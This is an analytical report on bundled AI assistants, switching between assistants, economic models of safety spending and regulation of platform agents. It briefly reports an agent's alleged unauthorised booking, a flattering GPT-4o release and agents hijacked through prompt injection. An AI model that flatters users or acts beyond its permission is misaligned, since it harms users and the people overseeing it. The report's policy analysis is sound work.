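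*Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI in creative work, puts ChatGPT's worldwide audience at 800 to 900 million people a week. It also reports that 36% of ChatGPT's monthly users used it on an average day, compared with 21% for Gemini. Google's distribution may bring many people to Gemini who use it only occasionally.

Many people use more than one assistant. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The shares of adults who have used each of the seven chatbots on Pew's list add up to 116%, so the average user has used about 2.3 of them. In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task.

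Zou's figures may be too high for Americans in general. A third of her participants had used Claude in the previous month, compared with 6% of adults, or about an eighth of chatbot users, in Pew's survey. Claude use may have grown in the four months between the surveys, but Zou recruited from an online panel, which probably overrepresents people who like trying new software.

Other data suggest that most people stick to one assistant. *Dream machine* reports that for most of 2025 fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's users visited a competitor, and that only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of four leading AI services. The visit figure may not count use of assistants inside other apps, and the market has changed since. Still, the gap between 10% and Zou's four in five suggests that having tried another assistant does not mean a user could easily leave this one.

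People who use several assistants gain some protection. Several people in *One Is Not Enough* checked important answers by asking a second assistant. One pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, then had ChatGPT check that evidence. This can catch an invented fact, but not a mistake that both models make.

Users also switch between assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. These numbers are tiny, but they show that ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, can lose customers to its rivals.

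The advantage of being built in is easier to see on phones. PYMNTS (2026), a trade publication on payments and technology, reported that 40% of people who used assistants on smartphones had used ChatGPT at least once, and 40% had used Gemini. Among people who used dedicated AI platforms, ChatGPT led by 83% to 48%, according to PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*. The two groups may differ in other ways, but Gemini did much better against ChatGPT on smartphones, where Google controls much of the software. In the smartphone group, 37% had also used the old Google Assistant, which PYMNTS attributes to its place as a default.

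### Whether the same freedom extends to agents

ChatGPT could grow without a platform because it mainly answers questions. Agents need access to other apps and can lose it, as ByteDance's phone assistant did with WeChat. A user can install a rival that gives better answers than Xiaowei, but better answers don't help if the user wants the assistant to order through a mini program.

Zou's task categories reflect this limit. They include coding, work, finding information and personal advice, all of which a person can do by typing into a separate app. Her finding that people choose different assistants for different tasks is therefore weak evidence about agents that act inside a messaging app or across a phone.

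Muse is partly a counterexample, since it could read Signal messages on Android phones and Macs even though Meta controls neither system. But it relied on broad permissions, such as access to whatever is on the screen. An outside agent that can't get a narrow permission, such as reading one conversation, may request a much broader one. Users who want to replace the platform owner's agent may then have to give the new agent access to more of their data.

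Users can realistically replace Copilot for work on documents stored on a PC. Replacing it is harder if their employer keeps everything in Microsoft's online services and decides which agents may connect to them. On Android, users' options will depend on their region. Even after Google opens most of Gemini's reserved features to rivals in the EU, a user in Canada may still need Gemini to get an agent with full access to their phone.

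## Does a captive user base raise or lower spending on safety?

A platform's owner might spend less on safety if its users are captive, because few of them would leave after an accident. It might also spend more, because a large and secure company can more easily pay for precautions and accept delays. Economists and philosophers have built models that support each view.

### The customer who is about to leave

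Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, analysed how a monopolist chooses the quality of its product. The monopolist considers what an improvement is worth to its marginal customer, who only just thinks the product is worth its price. The benefit to society depends on the improvement's value to all customers.

Suppose a company sells an assistant to a million subscribers and could remove a fault by spending $3 million on testing. The subscribers closest to cancelling mostly ask about football and would pay $1 more for the safer version. Others ask about their medicines and would pay more, so the average across all subscribers is $5. The company can raise its price by only $1 before people start to cancel, so the testing would bring in only $1 million. The company therefore doesn't do it, even though the subscribers together value it at $5 million.

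In symbols, let P(x, q) be the highest price at which x people will buy a product of quality q, and let C(x, q) be the cost of supplying them. The monopolist improves quality until

x × ∂P(x, q)/∂q = ∂C(x, q)/∂q

Society would want it to continue until

∫₀ˣ ∂P(v, q)/∂q dv = ∂C(x, q)/∂q

The right-hand side of both conditions is the cost of a little more quality. The left-hand side of the monopolist's condition is what the marginal customer would pay for that extra quality, multiplied by the number of customers. The left-hand side of the second condition is the sum of what each customer would pay for it.

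The monopolist can also spend too much on safety. If it has a million subscribers, and the one closest to leaving would pay $5 for the safer version while the average subscriber would pay $1, it will spend up to $5 million on something its subscribers value at $1 million. Under Spence's conditions, a monopolist therefore neglects safety only if the subscribers closest to leaving care less about it than the rest. The comparison also holds the number of customers fixed, although a monopolist may charge so much that it serves too few people.

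Most bundled assistants are free, so their owners can't raise the price. The customers closest to marginal are those who might give up WhatsApp or Windows because of the assistant. If there are few of them, making the assistant safer retains few customers, however much the others would value it. Those who might leave could also have unusual concerns. For example, a programmer who can easily switch operating systems may worry about screenshots of her work, while a pensioner who would never switch needs Copilot to give him correct information about his medicines.

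A regulator would also struggle to set the right level of quality. As Spence noted, it would need to know the average value of quality to all customers, which it can't learn from prices.

### More rivals, less caution

Competition could make AI less safe if caution slows development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

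When no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, every team settles on the same level:

safety level = µ / (h × n)

Here n is the number of teams, and µ measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. The hostility h is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

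When µ and hostility (h) are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If hostility falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams but is still 60% with five.

The teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. Extra teams lower the risk in only one situation, when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With µ at 5 and h at 0.5, the formula for that case gives a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five.

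A platform owner might be less desperate to win such a race, because it would still have its messaging or phone business if it lost. In the first formula, halving hostility reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. But an owner may fear that a rival's agent will come between it and its users, in which case losing the race could mean losing the platform too.

The model has one winner and one possible disaster, but several companies can sell assistants at once, and most mistakes affect only some users. It is more relevant to decisions about releasing powerful new AI systems, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays for extra testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

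Developers have behaved somewhat as the racing model predicts. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some cited what competitors might do. Having billions of users who can't easily leave didn't stop Google and Meta from weakening or dropping their pledges along with companies that have no such user base.

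### When competition pays for safety

Safety can also help a company compete. If accidents drive away customers or lead to fines, a safer assistant is cheaper to run, and the company can use the savings to take business from rivals.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this effect with one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or faces penalties. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee for the model, decides whether to pay for more training itself, and competes for customers.

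The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profits, because each wants to get ahead of the others. The supplier may spend too little, because its training benefits every agency but the fees it collects recover only part of that benefit.

In this model, more competition doesn't always mean more safety. Adding agencies lowers each one's profit and the amount it is willing to spend on safety. With enough agencies, the supplier's spending raises the total again, because one improvement by the supplier serves many firms.

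Safety spending also rises with the size of the market, but less than proportionally. If doubling the amount of safety training data halves the cost of accidents, each agency aims for twice as much data when the market is four times as large. A large owner would then spend more in total than a small one but less per user.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes, and doesn't include captive users. Adding them would reduce the firm's loss from each accident, so the firm would spend less on safety. The supplier's problem could matter for Siri AI, because Apple built its models on Google's technology and Google bears only part of the loss when iPhone users get a wrong answer. Google still has its own reasons to correct any error that also appears in Gemini.

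In both Tsoy's model and the older economics of reputation, a company has a reason to take care only if it has profits to lose. A firm loses its margin on each customer who leaves, so it loses very little if rivals have driven that margin down to almost nothing. Some market power can therefore support quality, as long as customers can still go elsewhere.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative guesses, not estimates for any real company. Suppose a company chooses its yearly safety spending, s, to minimise

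s + p(s) × U × (e × m + ℓ)

U is the number of users, e is the share who leave after a serious incident, and m is the yearly profit per user. ℓ is what the company has to pay per user in compensation or fines. The chance of an incident that year, p(s), falls as spending rises:

p(s) = 0.1 × exp(−s / $10 million)

With no spending on safety, the chance of an incident is 10%, and each extra $10 million cuts it by about 63%. Each user brings in $10 a year, and an incident affects every user.

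If an incident would cost the company more than $100 million, its best choice is

s = $10 million × ln(cost of an incident / $100 million)

If the cost is $100 million or less, it spends nothing, because even the first dollar would save it no more than a dollar.

| Company | Users | Share who leave | Liability per user | Safety spending | Chance of an incident | Expected number of people affected |
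|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 100 million | 30% | $0 | $11 million | 3.3% | 3.3 million |
| Large, with users free to leave | 1 billion | 30% | $0 | $34 million | 0.3% | 3.3 million |
| Bundled | 1 billion | 3% | $0 | $11 million | 3.3% | 33 million |
| Bundled | 1 billion | 1% | $0 | $0 | 10% | 100 million |
| Bundled | 1 billion | 1% | $1 | $24 million | 0.9% | 9.1 million |

Spending on safety rises with the number of users and falls as fewer of them are willing to leave. If the stand-alone company grew to a billion users who were just as willing to leave, it would triple its spending on safety, to $34 million. If only 1% of those billion users would leave, it would spend nothing.

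A bundled company with ten times as many users as the stand-alone one spends the same amount on safety if its users are a tenth as likely to leave, which puts the break-even chance of leaving at 3%. At that point, it still exposes ten times as many people to the same 3.3% chance of an incident.

Nobody knows the real share. The closest evidence comes from Allcott and colleagues' search experiment, in which Bing lost between zero and about 9 percentage points of its share when its results got worse. That range includes the break-even point, but bad search results are much less alarming than an assistant that leaks someone's messages.

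A liability of $1 per user makes the bundled company spend more than twice as much on safety as the stand-alone one, even though its users still don't leave. Some lawyers and politicians want to go further and make AI companies strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that this might not work, could discourage companies from releasing models openly, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A dollar per user is also hard to collect if the harm to each person is too small to be worth a lawsuit.

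The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. One is that users may not notice a fault, in which case being free to leave doesn't protect them. Most readers in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment missed the chatbot's bias. If only a quarter of the stand-alone company's users noticed a fault, the company would lose 7.5% of its users instead of 30%. An incident would then cost it $75 million, and it too would spend nothing.

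The formula also leaves out people who don't use the assistant. When X users had Grok undress people in photos, many of the victims weren't subscribers, so they couldn't respond by cancelling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this kind of abuse as its example of a market failure, because the company doesn't bear the victims' losses. Those losses would count in the formula only if a court or regulator made the company pay for them, which would raise ℓ.

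However, a platform owner could have much more at stake than $10 a year per user. If users angry about the assistant left the whole platform, and each had earned the owner $50 a year, even a 1% loss of users would justify $16 million of safety spending. A stand-alone company facing fierce competition could have less at stake. If its profit fell from $10 to $3 per user, an incident would cost it $90 million, which is too little to justify any safety spending, even though 30% of its users would leave.

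Finally, the example treats safety as a fixed cost. Some precautions cost money with every request, and Tencent has chosen a small model for Xiaowei to keep per-request costs down. If all safety costs grew in proportion to the number of users, the company with a billion users would need to spend $100 million for the same reduction in risk that $10 million buys in the table. With 1% leaving and a liability of $1, it would spend only about $9.5 million, which would lower the chance of an incident from 10% to 9.1%.

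### Platform owners compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

If captive users made companies careless, Google, Meta and other platform owners should do worse on safety than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no operating system or messaging app to build on. Two sets of ratings allow a rough comparison.

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, based on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. They used 37 indicators, including results on safety tests, responses to serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

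Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, looked only at companies' promises. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published policies for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. The researchers scored these policies on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

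| Company | Owns a large consumer platform | Grade from the Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Policy score from Stelling and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | No | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google | Yes | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | No | D− (0.88) | No policy |
| Alibaba | Yes | D− (0.87) | No policy |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | 16% |
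| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | No policy |
| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | No policy |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not rated | 18% |
| Apple | Yes | Not rated | Not rated |
| Tencent | Yes | Not rated | Not rated |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no dominant platform of their own, rank highest in both ratings. This fits the argument that captive users weaken the pressure for safety. But DeepSeek and Mistral have no such platform either, and they rank last in the index. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, scored 8% in Stelling and colleagues' study, one of the lowest scores.

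In the index, the four platform owners average 1.21 and the other five companies 1.32. This tiny gap depends on how one classifies xAI, which owns X but faces plenty of competition from other social networks. If xAI moves to the other group, the platform owners score higher, by 1.40 to 1.21.

On current harms, the category most relevant to everyday assistants, Google and OpenAI got a C, Anthropic a B−, Meta a D− and xAI an F. Platform owners therefore differ from one another at least as much as from the other companies. Meta's overall grade had risen from a D six months earlier, partly because it published a more detailed safety policy, while OpenAI's had slipped from a C+.

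Neither rating measures safety spending. Companies rarely disclose it, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor safety from poor transparency. One indicator in its rating is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing about policy. Stelling and colleagues scored promises, which a company may break. For example, xAI said it would publish test results for its models, then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Anthropic has also replaced the policy on which its 34% score was based.

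*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose policies all specify how capable a model must become before extra precautions apply. The companies differ in how firmly they commit themselves. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases that leave it free to decide later, while Meta did relatively well because it described in detail how its models could cause a catastrophe. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

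#### What companies publish about their models

The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic leads the industry in publishing how its models should behave and the standing instructions it gives them. Apple reported progress on the safety of Siri AI's models but gave no figures that outsiders could compare.

Transparency has declined at companies with and without a captive user base. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose what data they trained a model on. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. The 2025 edition also made several indicators stricter, which may account for some of the decline.

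On the same index's questions about how companies build their models, those that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as those that serve consumers or both. Business customers often ask for such information before they sign a contract, and few WhatsApp users would. Differences in score between platform owners and other companies may therefore partly reflect who their customers are.

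#### Microsoft's code of conduct

Microsoft has said it is willing to give up some speed. In November 2025 it set up a superintelligence team and promised to put human control before maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). On September 14, 2026, it released a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

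Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described the company's draft code of conduct to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for its future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Models must, for example, accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than get around a restriction to finish it, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

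One would expect this from an owner whose secure business lets it move more slowly. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train a model, and the code covers only Microsoft's own models, while Copilot has relied mainly on OpenAI's. Keeping the promise will hurt Microsoft's business only when a rival gains customers by ignoring such rules.

Microsoft has also taken steps that cost money now. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes an alliance with 18 universities on six continents whose researchers look for weaknesses in AI systems, and training to help older people recognise scams that use AI. The two present the company with different choices, because the scam training improves its reputation without delaying any product.

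#### Why so few companies can't settle the question

Nine or twelve companies are too few to separate the effect of captive users from the companies' other differences, which are almost as numerous as the companies. Anthropic's founders made safety a central aim from the start, DeepSeek and Alibaba work under Chinese law, and Mistral is much smaller than Google. Any of these differences could explain a company's safety grade.

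Following one company over time would be more informative, especially if its users suddenly became freer to leave. The European Commission's order on WhatsApp is a possible test because it lets rival assistants back in. But if Meta uses much the same models everywhere, any improvement in response to European competition would also reach Brazil and India, so a comparison between regions would miss it.

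Individual decisions don't settle the question either. Microsoft delayed Recall over security, and Meta says it did the same with Muse, although both companies own platforms that people can't easily leave. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though its users could easily leave.

### Competition between English hospitals

Hospitals offer better evidence because there are many of them and some have far more nearby rivals than others. Two studies of England's National Health Service looked at deaths after heart attacks and reached opposite conclusions.

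In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Propper, Burgess and Gossage studied British hospitals in the 1990s, when the government made them compete for contracts from the public bodies and doctors who bought care for patients. Hospitals with more competitors nearby had higher death rates but cut waiting times. Buyers could see prices and waiting times but had little public information about death rates. The researchers concluded that hospitals had cut waiting times at the expense of aspects of care that buyers couldn't observe.

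*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied a 2006 reform that let patients choose their hospital. This time, death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition, and the hospitals achieved this without spending more. The government now fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals couldn't compete on price. Patients and their doctors also had more information about quality than buyers had in the 1990s.

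Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to competition. Heart attack patients also go where the ambulance takes them, so their death rate is only a proxy for a hospital's overall quality of care. Still, the contrast suggests that the effect of competition depends on what customers can see and whether firms can compete on price instead of quality.

Free assistants cannot undercut each other on price, which was also true of the hospitals of 2006. But users can easily tell only whether an assistant is quick and friendly, not how often it makes mistakes about medicines or whether it favours a sponsor. In that respect, assistants are closer to the hospitals of the 1990s. If rivals compete for those users, they have good reason to work on speed and friendliness first.

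## Rules that open the platform or bind its owner

When users can't leave a platform or judge its bundled assistant, governments can try to change the owner's behaviour. Some rules make the owner give rival assistants better access to the platform, so that users have an alternative. Others require the owner to assess risks, report accidents or pay for harm, whether or not users can switch.

### Europe's order on Android

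On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. The order applies Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, which requires gatekeepers to share features of their operating systems free of charge. According to the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, the article also binds Apple for iPhones and iPads and Microsoft for Windows.

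The order covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to pass a security check first.

| What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google require a security check? |
|---|---|
| Start when the user holds down the home button | No |
| Start when the user says its wake word | No |
| Search the data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Offer suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
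| Use the live microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Use functions that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Operate apps in a hidden window | Yes |
| Change the phone's settings | Yes |
| Use the AI models that come with Android | No |
| Run its own models on the phone | No |
| Keep working in the background | No |

Google has until August 1, 2027 to provide these features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The April draft had set most of the deadlines at January 2027. According to the European Commission, Google can't reserve the features for the phone's default assistant, and it must give rivals any improvements to them as soon as its own services get them. Rosa, whose sister texted to ask about her flight, could then keep Gemini and still have a rival assistant suggest the flight number.

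The order is binding, but the procedure behind it doesn't allow fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). To fine Google, the Commission would have to open a separate investigation. A second decision that day requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, and AI chatbots that offer search can apply for it. Google has appealed against both decisions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes a Google director as saying the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android".

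The order makes exit easier by letting people replace Gemini as an agent without buying a new phone. It doesn't reduce Gemini's reach, since Gemini stays on the phone. Whether it gives Google more reason to improve Gemini depends on how many people switch. In Allcott and colleagues' search experiment, hardly anyone switched when the researchers merely offered them a choice.

### American limits on Google's contracts

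A US court has restricted the deals that put Gemini on phones. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. He ruled on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment on December 5. The remedies last six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

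The case was about search, but the remedies also cover Gemini. Google can no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app, the Justice Department announced. It also can't require phone makers to carry its AI products in return for a licence to the Google Play app store, according to *Judge Issues Judgment Outlining Injunctions In Antitrust Suits Against Google* (Mealey's, 2025). The September opinion, reproduced in Picker (*Antitrust*, 2025), also bars Google from paying for one app on condition that the phone carries another. Google must now renegotiate every year any contract that makes its AI app the default, which *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes as a chance for newer AI companies to compete.

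But Google can still pay to be the default, and few rivals can outbid it. State governments have asked an appeals court to ban such payments for search. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports their argument that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google has appealed too, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

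These remedies could reduce Gemini's exposure if phone makers choose other assistants, since defaults strongly affect what people use. However, phone makers may pick the assistant that pays them most even if another is safer. The remedies also let Google put Gemini in its own apps and don't require it to open the Android features covered by the European order.

### Access between apps in China

China has made platforms open up to one another before. In September 2021 its industry ministry told internet companies to stop blocking links to rivals' services, and Tencent began letting WeChat users open more outside links in private chats. That instruction didn't deal with AI agents.

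A voluntary standard published in Guangdong province in 2025 asks for an agent to have permission from both the user and the app it operates. Under that principle, WeChat could block ByteDance's phone assistant even when the user wanted to use it. The phone makers' assistants gained access to WeChat through a commercial arrangement with Tencent. Tencent could end that arrangement, so it gives users less security than a legal right of access would.

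### Does opening a phone make it less safe?

An agent with deep access bypasses the isolation that stops one phone app from reading another's data. As Apple (2026) told the Commission in May, encryption doesn't protect the data because the agent can read it after the phone has decrypted it. Someone with three agents has three programs that an attacker could hijack through prompt injection, and the attacker needs only one of the developers to have been careless.

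Asking for the user's permission is a weak defence. A scammer posing as a bank employee can phone a pensioner and talk him through every consent screen. The owner of the operating system can do more to protect him than an outside developer, which controls only its own app. The owner can see attacks across many phones, limit what each app receives and disable a dangerous app everywhere.

*Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, by two Google security executives (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), describes two gaps in the final order. Google can't require a security check before an app uses the live microphone, camera and screen, which spyware makers want to access. For features that have a check, such as operating other apps, Google must let users bypass it. The scammer could therefore persuade the pensioner to install an agent that had never passed a check and let it operate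 his banking app.

Google and Apple have assistants to protect from competition, so they would probably object to the order even if it were safe. But twelve outside security professionals signed Google's statement to support its call for the Commission to consult specialists. Several work for testing laboratories, which understand the problem well but could earn money from certifying agents.

#### Standards instead of exclusion

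The owner can also protect users by publishing security standards and admitting any assistant that meets them. Scott Morton thinks this option, together with users' own demand for agents that read their email, "effectively demolishes" the privacy argument. That is too strong, because specialists are still working out how to test agents. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that a European security standard for AI from December 2025 doesn't yet address the risks specific to agents.

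The final order does include such a system for the five restricted features:

1. Google publishes draft standards by February 1, 2027 and final ones by May 1.
2. A developer applies to Google or to an independent certifier.
3. The developer gets an answer within four weeks.
4. If Google later has consistent evidence that the assistant is causing serious and immediate harm, it can suspend the assistant's access.

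Apple was responding to the April draft, which had no such system, so the Commission has met part of its objection.

Google seems to have kept more control over this system than its executives suggest. Kleidermacher and Liderman, both Google executives, complain that certifiers could admit an agent without any oversight by Google. But *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), an independent critique that cites the order paragraph by paragraph, says that Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certificates.

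Wolters Kluwer sees that control as the problem. One criterion, that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", is so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether Google had rejected a rival fairly. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper must not choose which companies benefit from access. Google also has to publish less about its progress than the draft required, so developers will find it harder to spot a breach and complain.

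The fairest safeguard would be to test Gemini the same way as its rivals and publish the results together, since platform owners' assistants can have serious flaws too, as Copilot did with EchoLeak. The Commission requires the same consent rules for Gemini and its rivals for microphone or camera use, but its summary of the order doesn't mention certifying Gemini.

Another solution is the Trusted System Agent, the intermediary that Apple proposed for iPhones. Rosa's assistant could ask it for her flight number without being able to search her email. This would expose much less data. But the platform's owner would see every request its rivals made and could answer them slowly or badly. The proposal would be fair if the owner's assistant had to go through the same agent.

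Open access doesn't begin until 2027, so there is no good evidence yet on how many people it would harm. Apple complained that the Commission did not appear to have meaningfully involved the EU's cybersecurity agency. A public assessment by that agency, or counts of how often certified agents and Gemini are hijacked, would be better evidence than further statements from the companies.

### Risk assessments for large platforms

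The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on social networks, marketplaces and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not those users have alternatives. Every year, and before adding a feature likely to have a critical effect on risk, these platforms must assess how their service could cause harm. They must then reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish reports. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

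In April 2024, the Commission enforced the duty to assess a feature's risks before launch. TikTok had released an app in France and Spain that paid people in vouchers for watching videos, and the Commission opened a case because TikTok hadn't submitted a risk assessment first. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it promised never to bring them back to the EU. This duty could also cover an assistant that a platform suddenly gives to all its users.

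However, the act's coverage depends on where the assistant appears. The act covers Grok when it replies on X. Because private messaging is excluded, the Commission applied the extra duties in January 2026 only to WhatsApp's channels, which broadcast to the public. A private conversation with Meta AI in WhatsApp therefore seems to fall outside those duties. Siri, Gemini as a phone assistant and Copilot in Word also seem to fall outside them, because operating systems and office programs aren't online platforms under the act.

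The act gives owners a stronger incentive to be careful but does not change how easily people can leave the platform. It is weakest for agents working in private accounts, where the agents have the most access to people's affairs.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to the model behind an assistant, largely regardless of whether people use the assistant in WhatsApp, on a phone or on a website. Since August 2, 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the authorities.

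The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the Commission can also add a model because of how many people or businesses use it. A platform's reach can therefore bring its model under stricter rules.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The EU has postponed the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later, but those rules wouldn't normally cover an assistant that answers questions or books a table.

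A code of practice explains how companies can meet the duties for general-purpose models. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the part on safety, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the law and show by other means that it does.

The act probably won't prevent the most profitable kind of steering. It has banned manipulative AI since February 2025, but only when the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered readers towards sponsored books, but each reader lost very little, so a shopping assistant that did the same to millions of people might be legal.

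### Consumer protection in the United States

American authorities rely mostly on older laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. These laws can apply to an assistant wherever it appears, and penalties make harm more expensive for the owner even if no user leaves. Authorities usually enforce them only after people have been hurt or misled.

Some owners are already under long-lasting orders. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion over its handling of users' data. It also agreed to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before release, including those in WhatsApp. Muse seems to fall under this duty. The faults Meta's employees reported in launch week suggest internal review doesn't guarantee a safe product.

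In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, Snap and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. States went further in 2026. In January, Kentucky sued Character.AI, which makes a popular companion chatbot, under the state's consumer protection law, and California began investigating xAI's Grok.

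Meta also made a concession that month when it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters (chatbots with invented personalities), shortly before New Mexico took it to trial over child safety. Meta said it was preparing a new version with parental controls, so the trial may not have been the reason. Teenagers could still use Meta AI itself, but Meta had withdrawn an AI product from them across all its apps while they had no easy way to leave.

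Character.AI is a stand-alone app, so these laws don't single out platform owners. They also work better against faults that are easy to prove. A state can show a court an explicit conversation with a child, but proving hidden favouritism in shopping advice would take thousands of comparisons.

### A real off switch

Regulators could also require smaller changes that no platform owner has fully adopted. The simplest is a single switch that turns off an assistant everywhere in a product and keeps it off after updates.

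The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to let people uninstall most apps from an operating system, but that rule doesn't cover a feature inside a messaging app, such as the Meta AI button in WhatsApp.

An off switch would protect people who object to an assistant, but it would probably reduce exposure only slightly, because many people would never look for it. Leaving the assistant off until people turn it on would reduce exposure much more, as it did with Recall, but it would also keep some people from finding a feature they would have liked. A reasonable compromise would be to leave simple question-answering on and require users to opt in before the assistant reads their private messages or acts for them.

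Neither version protects other people. Tom's illness would still end up in Muse's memory if Priya left her assistant on.

### Releasing updates in stages

An owner can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a small share of users first. Suppose a company with a billion users releases an update to 1% of them, then to 10%, then to everyone, and stops if it finds a fault. If it has a 90% chance of spotting the fault at each of the first two stages, the fault will reach 28 million people on average instead of a billion. If the chance is only 10%, the fault will reach 820 million.

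Staged release works well for visible faults and poorly for hidden ones. In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released an update with a visible fault to all its customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start, so technicians had to repair them one by one. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages.

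OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is closer to the second kind, because users in its trial liked it. A slower release would have helped only if OpenAI had been measuring flattery or had waited long enough for complaints to build up.

Staged release also delays fixes. When Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability, for example, giving everyone the fix at once was safer for customers than staging it. A rule requiring staged release would need an exception for urgent security fixes. Platform owners could readily follow a staged-release rule, because even 1% of their users is enough to reveal quite rare faults.

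### Public incident reports

Outsiders learned about Muse's strange messages and its alleged unauthorised booking because employees' internal posts reached journalists. A duty to report such incidents publicly would make their disclosure depend less on luck and let researchers compare assistants.

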